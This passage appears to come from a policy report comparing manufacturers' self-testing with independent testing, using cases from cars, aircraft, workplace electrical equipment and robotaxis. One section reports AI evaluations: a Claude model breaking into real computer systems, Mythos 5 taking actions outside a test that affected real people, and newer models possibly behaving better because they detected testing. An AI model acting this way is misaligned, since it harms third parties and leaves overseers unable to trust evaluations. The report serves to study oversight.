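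An independent laboratory following the official procedure would also have passed Volkswagen's cars, though people often cite this case as an argument against letting manufacturers test their own. Engineers at West Virginia University showed this more or less by accident in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They tested three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens. Both Volkswagens met the standard on rollers in a California regulator's laboratory, but when measured on the road with portable equipment, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The engineers' independence helped, since Volkswagen had no wish to look, but they found the problem because they departed from the official test.

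Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker owned by Toyota, is a clearer case of a company falsifying its own tests. After a whistleblower exposed rigged side-impact tests in 2023, the company appointed an outside committee. That December, the committee reported 174 irregularities affecting 64 models, the oldest from 1989. Staff had put false statements in test reports in 143 cases, altered the car or the test in 28, and manipulated the raw data in three. In some crash tests, engineers set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's crash sensors. The committee blamed tight development schedules and the pressure to pass at the first attempt.

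Japan requires government approval before a car goes on sale, so Daihatsu's cars went through a stricter system than American self-certification. But the approvals relied partly on the company's own tests, and the authorities did not notice the falsification for more than 30 years. An official who reads a company's report without seeing the test is unlikely to catch a false entry. When Japan's transport ministry rechecked the cars, most met the standards, so they would probably have passed honest tests. However, the ministry revoked the approval of three models, and Daihatsu recalled more than 300,000 cars whose doors might stay locked after a side impact. The false reports matter even if most of the cars were safe, because a regulator that can't trust the reports can't tell which cars are dangerous.

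Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

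In its 2020 final report, the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to an unwanted activation of MCAS within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Several employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew this, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the employee representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

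Boeing's testing worked in this case. A simulator session exposed a fatal weakness six years before the first crash, but the company mishandled the result. Boeing's engineers probably knew more about MCAS than an outside test team would have, so an outside team might have been less likely to find the weakness. Requiring Boeing to report every test of a safety-critical assumption to an official not on its payroll would have addressed the failure more directly than replacing the testers.

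### Outside reviews of AI developers

Outsiders have begun to check the safety claims of companies that develop advanced AI models. The best-documented examples involve Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models. Their work concerns software, not robots, but it offers an unusual chance to compare a developer's assessment with an outsider's view of much the same evidence.

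*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

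Jurkovic and colleagues agree with the conclusion, but their agreement is only modest support for it, because they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

Two other METR reviews followed the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that an earlier Claude model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Reassuring evidence had appeared after the model's release. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its own staff, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". This mistake is easy to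 make by accident, but one answer is 6% of a survey that small.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public wording was true, but it made a close call sound settled. Outsiders could not easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,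 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers.

METR accepted the developer's conclusion in all three reviews, so the reviews are poor evidence that developers reach wrong conclusions. The criticism is about what would happen if the risk were higher. A developer using a method that cannot detect a dangerous model will conclude that every model is safe, and will be correct as long as the models are in fact safe.

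Preparing records for an outsider has also led a developer to find an incident that its own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The scan identified three. While assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth in a set it had overlooked.

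The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being tested. The second possibility resembles the Volkswagen software, except that nobody would have had to program the behaviour. Changing who runs the test does not remove this problem, and a robot with a learned control model might have it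 too.

### What makers do better

The maker usually understands its product better than anyone else, and outside testers can depend heavily on that knowledge. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed it mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. For the earlier Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and that it has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Robot makers have a comparable advantage because they know what data they trained the control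 model on and which parts broke during development.

Makers can also test earlier than outside laboratories can. A laboratory normally receives a finished product, when a weak joint or a badly placed sensor is expensive to change, whereas the maker can test the joint before building the arm. Most of the safety benefit of testing may come from fixing faults at this stage. A law that moved all testing outside the company would lose that benefit, but few people propose one. The practical dispute is over who runs the last test before sale and who sees the records of earlier tests.

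The maker also loses money when a bad product gets through. The emissions scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, and Daihatsu had to stop shipping every model it made. Losses that large give companies a strong reason to find faults before release, and the firms that responded by testing carefully don't appear in a list of scandals. But the threat did not deter Volkswagen or Daihatsu. The losses come years later and fall on the whole company, while the engineer running the test has a deadline this month. The threat is weaker still for a robot maker with too few assets to pay damages.

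## What must be tested before a machine enters a workplace?

American workplace law regulates employers more than manufacturers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives every employer a "general duty" to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. More detailed standards require, for example, guards on moving parts and a locked-off power supply during repairs. A factory that puts workers beside an unguarded press breaks these rules, but the company that sold the press does not. European machinery law places duties on manufacturers.

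OSHA enforces most of its rules after a machine is running. In *An OSHA View on Robot Safety*, Price and Marcinko (2022) explain that the agency's inspectors come without notice, usually after an injury report or a complaint. However, OSHA requires an independent laboratory to approve some products before anyone uses them at work.

### Products that need a laboratory's approval

OSHA has counted 37 types of product that need approval from a nationally recognized testing laboratory (NRTL). Electrical equipment is the largest type, but OSHA's *Type of Products Requiring NRTL Approval* also lists sprinkler systems, fire doors, acetylene torches and hoists for scaffolds. Many of these products can burn, electrocute or drop a worker because of a fault the worker could not have seen. OSHA has said it does not require laboratory approval for protective gear such as helmets because a user or inspector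 can generally check it by eye.

In a letter, OSHA (2013) said that the electrical category includes industrial machinery that runs on electricity. The letter also describes an exception for equipment built for one particular customer. The manufacturer may use its own test data to determine that such equipment is safe, and the employer must keep that data for inspectors. The exception does not cover machines that the manufacturer builds repeatedly for different customers.

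### From the laboratory to the factory floor

According to OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010), a company that wants to sell a portable work lamp to American factories first needs a laboratory that OSHA has recognised for the relevant test standard. Standards organisations write the standards. OSHA recognises each laboratory only for particular ones and audits it once a year.

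The laboratory tests a sample or prototype of the lamp. If the lamp passes, the laboratory inspects the factory to check that the production line will make lamps that match the sample. If the factory also passes, the laboratory issues a certificate and lets the company put the laboratory's mark on each lamp. It typically returns to the factory two to four times a year, since a company could submit a good sample and later switch to cheaper wire.

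The employer has to make sure the lamp carries a valid mark. The CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements, does not satisfy OSHA on its own. If a later repair or modification changes the lamp's design, its approval lapses, and an employer that keeps using the lamp breaks the law.

### The dispute over makers' declarations

The European Commission's 2008 request to OSHA covered electrical products it called "low-risk". The EU already accepted makers' declarations for most ordinary electrical goods. A European maker can test its own product, or pay someone else to, and must keep a technical file for at least ten years after production ends. National authorities check some products on sale. The EU still requires outside approval for riskier equipment, such as electrical equipment for explosive atmospheres.

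OSHA asked the public 45 questions, received 74 comments and published its refusal in December 2010. The Commission had argued that European workers were at least as safe from electrical accidents as Americans, and that faulty products seldom caused such accidents. It also said that laboratory approval added unnecessary costs and kept European exporters out of the American market. It said that only one electrical product, a steam iron, had caused a fatal accident in the EU in ten years. An outside laboratory had tested the iron, but the maker had modified it during production. OSHA replied that the Commission had not explained which records it had searched, and it thought the case of the iron showed why someone should inspect factories.

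OSHA compared 2005 injury figures, counting injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days in the United States and more than three days in the EU.

| Cause of injury | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment | 510 (0.46 per 100,000 workers) | 1,584 (0.87 per 100,000) |
| All contact with electricity | 1,960 (1.76 per 100,000) | 5,510 (3.01 per 100,000) |

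OSHA admitted that the comparison had "obvious problems". The two sides collected their figures differently, their categories may not match, and neither counted injuries from products that failed to meet a standard. The gap is also nearly as wide in the second row, which includes wiring accidents that product approval would not prevent. Something other than product approval may therefore explain much of the difference.

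Authorities from 15 European countries tested 226 portable lamps and found that 162 failed at least one technical requirement, including 74 with serious hazards. In a second project, authorities from 20 countries tested 210 extension-cord sets. Only one in six fully complied, and the authorities judged about 58% unsafe enough to justify a sales ban or recall. Several commenters objected that the authorities had chosen these products partly because of their poor record. OSHA replied that unsafe goods had still reached the market. The results show that declarations can fail badly in a market full of cheap products, but they don't give a failure rate for electrical goods in general. OSHA also had no comparable tests of lamps approved by an outside laboratory.

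Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products and writes standards, reported that the share of products that failed UL's first test ranged from 14% for fire protection equipment to 45% for lighting. UL estimated that at least 20% of the products submitted to it would probably have gone on sale with faults without its review. The Commission replied that makers test prototypes to find faults, and would correct them under either system. OSHA pointed out that the Commission had no data showing that makers would find as many faults as laboratories do. The argument could not be settled because nobody had measured how many faults makers would find. UL had a commercial interest in the answer, and it did not explain how it had reached its estimate.

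### Why OSHA refused

Commenters on both sides agreed that no American or European data could show whether products with outside approval were safer than products without it. OSHA could change its rule only with substantial evidence that the new system would give workers a high degree of protection, so without that evidence it kept the existing rule. Its decision is therefore only weak support for the claim that independent testing prevents more injuries. OSHA also said that it was not calling the European system deficient for Europe.

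OSHA also objected that with declarations, nobody checks that the maker is competent to test, the maker profits from a pass, and authorities look at products only after they are on sale. Dealing with bad products at that stage requires powers to recall, ban and confiscate them. OSHA lacked these powers, and Congress would have had to change the law to grant them.

Cost was another obstacle. OSHA estimated that supervising makers' declarations would cost it about $360 million a year, compared with about $1 million for its laboratory programme. Its entire budget was about $558 million. These figures cover only OSHA's own spending, not what makers pay laboratories. European governments seem to have spent much less, since most had fewer than ten inspectors enforcing the rules on electrical goods. But a Commission staff document called enforcement of EU product law "unsatisfactory", so low spending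 may have been part of the problem.

OSHA considered two compromises that would have divided testing and certification between makers and outside laboratories. A technology trade group suggested that laboratories test the products and makers issue the certificates. OSHA rejected this because nobody would inspect the factories. The electronics company Philips suggested that makers apply to OSHA for permission to run the tests, while laboratories still certified the products. OSHA thought this had merit because factory inspections could continue, but doubted that it could supervise so many makers. OSHA already let laboratories accept a vetted maker's test results, so it seems to have cared about continuing outside checks at least as much as about who ran the first test.

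Some commenters asked why electrical goods needed outside approval when American car makers certify their own vehicles. OSHA answered that a few large, well-known companies make most cars, and that recalls cost them a lot. Many electrical goods come from small firms, often abroad, that regulators can struggle to reach. Robot makers share features with both groups. A $20,000 humanoid is expensive to recall, but its maker may be a young company with little reputation or money to lose.

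### Do workplace inspections reduce injuries?

OSHA relies on inspections for most hazards that laboratories do not test, but it is hard to measure whether inspections work because inspectors tend to visit workplaces where something has already gone wrong. AISP (2014), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

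California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which made a better comparison possible. In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared these workplaces with similar ones that were eligible but not picked. They used 409 matched pairs, according to Workers' Comp Perspectives (2012). Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

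Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers found no discernible effect of inspections on companies' survival, sales or credit ratings, or on employment and wages.

The study is good evidence for inspecting workplaces that are already operating. It does not measure pre-deployment testing, because the inspectors did not decide whether a machine could be sold. OSHA's 2010 review found no comparable evidence on laboratory approval.

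### What covers an industrial robot

According to OSHA's *Robotics*, the agency has no specific standards for the robotics industry. Employers must follow its general rules on machine guarding, electrical safety and locking off power. Where no specific rule fits, an inspector can cite an employer under the general duty clause and use an industry standard to show that the hazard was recognised. Price and Marcinko counted two general-duty citations from 2020 to 2022 that referred to robot industry standards, and both followed deaths. In one case, a robot completed an automatic cycle and pinned a worker against a guardrail. By contrast, OSHA cited its general machine-guarding rule 1,279 times in the 2021 financial year, although some of those cases may also have involved robots.

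The main industry standard is the international ISO 10218, which in 2025 had its first major revision since 2011. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that combine a robot with tools, sensors and barriers for a particular job (ManufacturingTomorrow, *Updated ISO 10218*, 2025). The American version, R15.06-2025, adopts both parts. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists a third part on the use of robot cells, the enclosed or monitored areas where robots work. R15.06 is voluntary in the United States (Mehta, *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*, 2025).

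The revision spells out requirements for functional safety, meaning that the parts of the control system that protect people, such as an emergency stop, work when needed. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and new classes of robot, with matching test methods for functional safety, according to OEM Magazine. Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025) reports that the term "collaborative application" has replaced "collaborative robot". The new term makes sense because the danger depends on the job as well as the machine. Even a light, slow arm may be dangerous when it carries a knife.

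The people who install and use a robot do much of the safety assessment. Price and Marcinko explain that R15.06 calls on integrators and employers to carry out risk assessments and add the necessary safeguards. This puts the assessment close to the workplace, but both have a commercial interest in getting the robot running.

Laboratories use the robot test standards on OSHA's laboratory list to test products. These standards create no duties for employers, so they don't contradict OSHA's statement that it has no robot standards. One of them, UL 1740, covers industrial robots. OSHA (2025) added UL 3300, for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, with effect from 31 December 2025, after receiving no comments on the proposal. Adding a test standard doesn't require anyone to test a new type of product, because the laboratory programme covers only equipment that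 already needs approval. An electric robot that cleans an office may need a laboratory's mark as electrical equipment, but the same robot in a private home does not. ISO 10218 doesn't cover consumer robots either, so a home humanoid such as NEO falls outside both systems.

### How far the precedent goes

The laboratory programme is a precedent for compulsory independent testing, but it works with defined types of product and settled standards. OSHA's *UL LLC* (2025) gives three conditions for adding a test standard. The standard must cover a type of product that already needs approval, apply to a product rather than a component, and specify safety tests, not rules for installation or performance in operation. A standard for testing a learned control model by itself would probably fail the second condition, because the model is a component of a robot.

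Software updates would cause another difficulty. A change to an approved product's features or design can void its approval. This rule is workable for a lamp that stays the same for years, but if OSHA applied it strictly to a robot that gains new abilities every month, a laboratory might have to reapprove the robot every month. Even without an update, a robot might not behave in the workplace as it did in the laboratory. OSHA's manual for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, says that artificial intelligence lets robots adjust their own programming in response to sensors, which can introduce new hazards.

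A testing requirement can also keep a useful technology out of workplaces if no one is willing to do the testing. Operators of mechanical power presses, which stamp metal, once had to start every stroke with a hand control or pedal. A newer system used sensors to start the stroke once the operator's body was out of the danger zone. Factories in one foreign country had used it safely for over 30 years, according to Oregon OSHA. In 1988 OSHA allowed the system in the United States if a recognised outside organisation validated it. More than 25 years later, no organisation had applied to do so and American factories were not using the system, The Fabricator reported. A trade association for metalworking companies complained that the rule held validators to "an unattainable standard".

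Perlo and colleagues doubt that existing consumer-safety laboratories could evaluate embodied AI, so a law that required their approval could have the same result. The precedent is strongest for the parts of a robot that resemble products laboratories already test, such as the wiring, battery and emergency stop. Lawmakers could require outside tests of those parts without waiting for a reliable way to test the control model.

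## Who tests cars before they are sold?

Carmakers in the United States and Europe test their own designs for years before sale. In the United States they then certify the cars themselves, while in Europe they need type approval before they can sell them.

### From the 1966 Act to a recall

Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused American carmakers of neglecting dangers they knew about. Public anger helped push the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act through Congress the following year. The Act required the federal government to write minimum standards for vehicle performance. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. In 1972, in a case Chrysler brought over crash-test dummies, a federal appeals court ruled that an objective test must give the same result whenever it is repeated under the same conditions, and that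 passing must depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

Once NHTSA has issued a standard, the carmaker determines for itself that its car complies and certifies this on a label. The law forbids a company to certify a car if, with reasonable care, it would have known that the certificate was false or misleading.

For its spot checks, NHTSA buys selected vehicles from ordinary dealers each year, so a maker cannot supply a specially prepared one. Independent laboratories under contract test them. The agency publishes its test procedures and advises makers to run more severe tests of their own, to leave a margin. Independent laboratories therefore test only some American cars, and only after they have gone on sale.

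When a car fails a test, the maker can inspect it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. If NHTSA confirms the failure, it presses for a recall. A maker that refuses gets a public hearing before the agency makes a final decision. Since 1974 the law has required makers to repair recalled cars for free. NHTSA can also seek a recall for a safety defect in a car that meets every standard, which matters a great deal for software.

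### Type approval in Europe

In the European Union, a carmaker applies for type approval to one member state's authority, such as Germany's KBA or the Dutch RDW. A testing body that the authority has designated, called a technical service, runs the required tests or watches the maker run them. If the authority grants approval, it holds in every member state. The maker then issues a certificate with each car, declaring that the car matches the approved type, and the authority checks that the factory keeps to the design.

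This gives an outsider a veto, but the outsider may still depend on the maker. The maker chooses the country where it seeks approval and pays the technical service, and for some requirements an authority may designate the maker's own test department. An authority that relies on a maker's reports can also miss false ones, as happened with Daihatsu in Japan.

The EU rewrote its rules after the Volkswagen scandal. Since September 2020, member states have had to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car. These rules add the kind of check after sale that the United States has long relied on.

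### Have vehicle standards saved lives?

The most detailed estimate of lives saved comes from Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2015) puts the American total from 1960 to 2012 at 613,501. The yearly figure rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts account for more than half of the total.

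Kahane estimated how many lives seat belts saved from the number of belted people who died, because prevented deaths can't be counted directly. NHTSA estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death in the front seat of a car by 45%. If 5,500 belted people died, 10,000 would have died without belts (5,500 ÷ 0.55), so belts saved 4,500. The result depends heavily on the 45% estimate. If belts cut the risk by only 30%, they would have saved about 2,360 lives for the same 5,500 deaths.

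Kahane's total also measures the effect of the technologies, while the case for compulsory standards depends on how much the law added. The total includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before any standard required it, and improvements that no standard ever required. Seat belts save only the people who wear them, so some of the credit belongs to the traffic laws that made wearing them compulsory. About 14% of Americans wore belts in 1983, before states began to require it, and 86% did in 2012.

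The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that the standards had saved any lives on balance. Drivers who feel safer may take more risks, causing extra crashes that offset part of the benefit and harm pedestrians too. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to model how road deaths varied with factors such as income, speed and drinking, then projected the model forward to 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the new equipment, so actual deaths should have been well below the projection, but the total was not. Fewer car occupants had died than projected, but more pedestrians had, and there were more nonfatal accidents.

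A projection from 19 years of national totals can be wrong for many reasons, and in 1972 a large share of the cars on the road predated the standards. In *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), Leon Robertson made a more direct comparison between cars built under the standards and older cars, using crash records from 1975 to 1978. He credited the federal standards with about 37,000 fewer deaths over those four years and found no offsetting rise in deaths among people outside the car. This method also has a weakness, because old cars wear out and tend to have different drivers.

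In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used the fact that states adopted seat-belt laws at different times to estimate the laws' effects. They found that belts reduced deaths overall and found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless. But their estimate of how many lives belts save was well below NHTSA's. Peltzman's claim of a complete offset therefore looks wrong, and Kahane's total probably overstates what the law achieved.

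Tests run by outsiders, which carmakers don't have to pass, also seem to have helped. Since the late 1970s, NHTSA has crashed new cars at a higher speed than its standard required and published the scores. Kahane found in 1994 that in head-on crashes between cars of similar weight, a belted driver was 20% to 25% less likely to die in a car with a good score than in one with a poor score.

### Is type approval safer than self-certification?

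No study of this kind shows whether approval before sale saves more lives than self-certification. In 2023, about 46 people per million died on the roads in the EU and about 120 per million in the United States. But Americans drive much farther, in larger vehicles and on different roads, so the gap may have nothing to do with the approval system.

Comparing how well cars protect people in a crash is more informative. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden did this in a 2015 study funded by a carmakers' trade group. They found that cars built to European rules protected people better when the front of one vehicle struck the side of another, while cars built to American rules did better in rollovers.

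Even that result doesn't isolate the effect of advance approval, because the cars were also built to different standards. To do that, a researcher would need to compare cars built to the same standards, some approved in advance and others certified by their makers. OSHA found the same gap in the evidence when it compared laboratory approval with makers' declarations.

### Zoox and Tesla

Self-certification is harder to apply to robotaxis without manual controls, because several federal standards assume a human driver. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. A company whose car has no pedals can ask NHTSA for an exemption, or certify the car anyway and argue that the requirement does not apply. Zoox and Tesla took different routes in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, describes Zoox as asking for permission and Tesla as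 declaring itself compliant. Zoox had also certified its own vehicle at first, before it sought an exemption.

| | Zoox robotaxi | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Maker certifies the vehicle | June 2022 | By September 2026 |
| NHTSA orders it to justify the certificate | September 2022 | 10 September 2026 |
| NHTSA opens an audit query | March 2023 | 3 September 2026 |
| NHTSA reports what it found | December 2024 | Nothing published by early November 2026 |
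| Exemption | August 2025 for demonstrations, July 2026 for paid service | Tesla did not apply |

Zoox, which Amazon owns, said publicly that its safety staff had certified the vehicle after physical tests, computer simulations and engineering analyses. NHTSA's engineers inspected two of the vehicles and disagreed. Their report listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight safety rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Zoox then applied for an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles, and the agency granted it on condition that Zoox remove or cover every claim that the vehicles complied with the rules (NHTSA, 2025).

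That report came two and a half years after Zoox's certificate, and by then Zoox had a small pilot fleet on public roads. The investigation covered only 64 vehicles, and the same delay would matter more for a company building thousands. The episode doesn't prove that Zoox's tests were dishonest. Much may have depended on how to read rules that mention a driver when the vehicle has none. Still, if Zoox made an error, an investigation could catch it only after the vehicles were on the road.

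The exemption for paid service required much more before approval. NHTSA had to publish the application, invite comments and find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on wipers and brakes, and NHTSA (2026) limits it to two years. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but may not sell them to the public. Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops, and publish maps of where the vehicles run.

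NHTSA also attached an operational authorisation, a newer tool that sets out what the fleet may do at first. The agency can widen or tighten it later without reopening the whole exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that fixed terms suited these vehicles badly because their abilities change so much over their lifetime. In effect, the United States now has staged premarket approval for a small class of cars, similar to the two-stage policy that Guerreiro and colleagues favour.

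Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency wants to know how much Tesla's certification of the car depended on deciding that some safety standards do not apply to it (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, NHTSA, 2026). A week later it sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. A false or incomplete reply could bring penalties of up to $139 million. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules for human-operated vehicles were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself.

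Tesla's argument has some basis. A brake pedal is useless in a car that nobody drives, and NHTSA proposed in June to drop the requirement for such cars. But the agency says its existing standards remain in force until it finishes rewriting them. Self-certification lets a carmaker act on its own reading of a rule, and the regulator then has to show that the reading was wrong. Under type approval, Tesla would have had to persuade the regulator before anyone rode in the car.

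Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla did reply, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Passengers and other road users therefore cannot read the evidence that NHTSA has. Zoox's application also had confidential appendices, but the public could read and comment on the rest.

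Tesla may yet follow Zoox and seek an exemption. In July NHTSA changed its rules so that vehicles already built can qualify, and the roughly 1,000 Cybercabs would fall within the yearly limit. A final rule on brake pedals could also resolve part of the dispute.

### Why a compliant car may still drive badly

The federal standards cover lamps, mirrors, brakes, door locks, airbags, fuel systems and other equipment, but not how well a Cybercab or a Zoox drives. A robotaxi could meet all of them and still drive past a stopped school bus. In 1966 all drivers were people, and the states judged their driving through licensing.

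Most American robotaxis need no exemption because they are ordinary cars with sensors and computers added, so they fully meet the federal standards, as the law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Oddly, this means NHTSA expects a safety case, a testing history and an account of what the driving software can perceive from a company that removes the pedals, while a company that keeps them can put similar software on the road without submitting any of this to the agency. A state may still require a permit.

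The review of exempted vehicles may not last. NHTSA is rewriting the standards that mention drivers, and its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that exemptions may no longer be necessary once the rewrite is done. Unless there is a standard for driving performance by then, makers of cars without pedals will also avoid the only advance federal review of how their cars drive.

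For now, NHTSA relies on evidence from cars already on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Before that, it often learned of them from the news. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. Zoox then recalled its 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke. Waymo had recently recalled thousands after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A software recall can correct a whole fleet faster than a recall to replace faulty airbags, but Waymo's fix came after its cars had already driven among workers.

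### American proposals to test the driving

NHTSA has been working towards a test of driving since at least 2020, when it asked the public in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) how it might define and assess safe automated driving. In January 2025 it proposed a programme called AV STEP in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). Participating companies would have submitted to federal oversight, including an independent assessment of their safety processes, and reported more data. Participation would have been voluntary, so a company with a compliant car and a poor safety record could have stayed out. AV STEP is not among the five main lines of work that the agency listed in July 2026.

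The current plan is more ambitious and could be compulsory. An NHTSA agenda item quoted by Sidley describes a list of "behavioral competencies" that an automated driving system would have to show in tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The first step is again to ask for public comment. Morrison hopes to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA is also funding a $5 million research consortium to gather data for them, but the three-year project was announced in July 2026 and will probably still be running when his term ends.

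Morrison wants a maker to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. Self-certification depends on that, because a company cannot fairly certify its car against a test it cannot run. But a driving system can learn the published scenarios without learning to drive well in others. An examiner could vary the scenarios from car to car, but the law requires repeatable results, which makes that harder. NHTSA might get around this by fixing the rules for generating scenarios and keeping the specific scenarios secret, although courts would have to accept that such a test was objective.

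Congress could instead require a safety case. A draft of the SELF DRIVE Act that House members considered in early 2026 would make developers prepare one for an automated driving system. Unless the law also required someone to approve the document, the maker would certify its own driving system much as it now certifies its own brakes. NHTSA would still gain a written argument to hold the company to after a crash. In June, the law firm Covington judged in *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) that the path to a comprehensive federal law remained uncertain.

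### Approval of automated driving in Britain and Europe

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle may drive itself on the road only if the government has authorised it as able to do so safely and legally. The government must set safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. For each authorised vehicle, one company takes legal responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with pilot services earlier.

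The Act addresses the maker's conflict of interest by making it a crime for a company to give the regulator false safety information or withhold safety information. The penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured, and a senior manager can also be liable. The maker still produces most of the evidence, but the people who sign it take a greater risk if they misrepresent it. Under such a rule, the Boeing employees who knew of the alarming simulator result would have had to weigh the risk of prosecution.

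The EU adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles in 2022, at first only for small production runs. The approval authority reviews the maker's safety management and has the vehicle driven on test tracks and public roads. The United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules has drafted a worldwide equivalent based on a safety case, an audit of the company, physical tests and monitoring in service. In early 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on the draft and on how it might relate to American rules. Adopting its technical content would not commit the United States to type approval, because the underlying treaty lets each country choose how to enforce the rules.

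Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), shows how the two approaches apply to the same product. It steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human watches and remains responsible. In the United States, Tesla released it through software updates without anyone's approval. About 2.9 million vehicles had the system by October 2025, when NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that cars using it had run red lights and entered opposing lanes.

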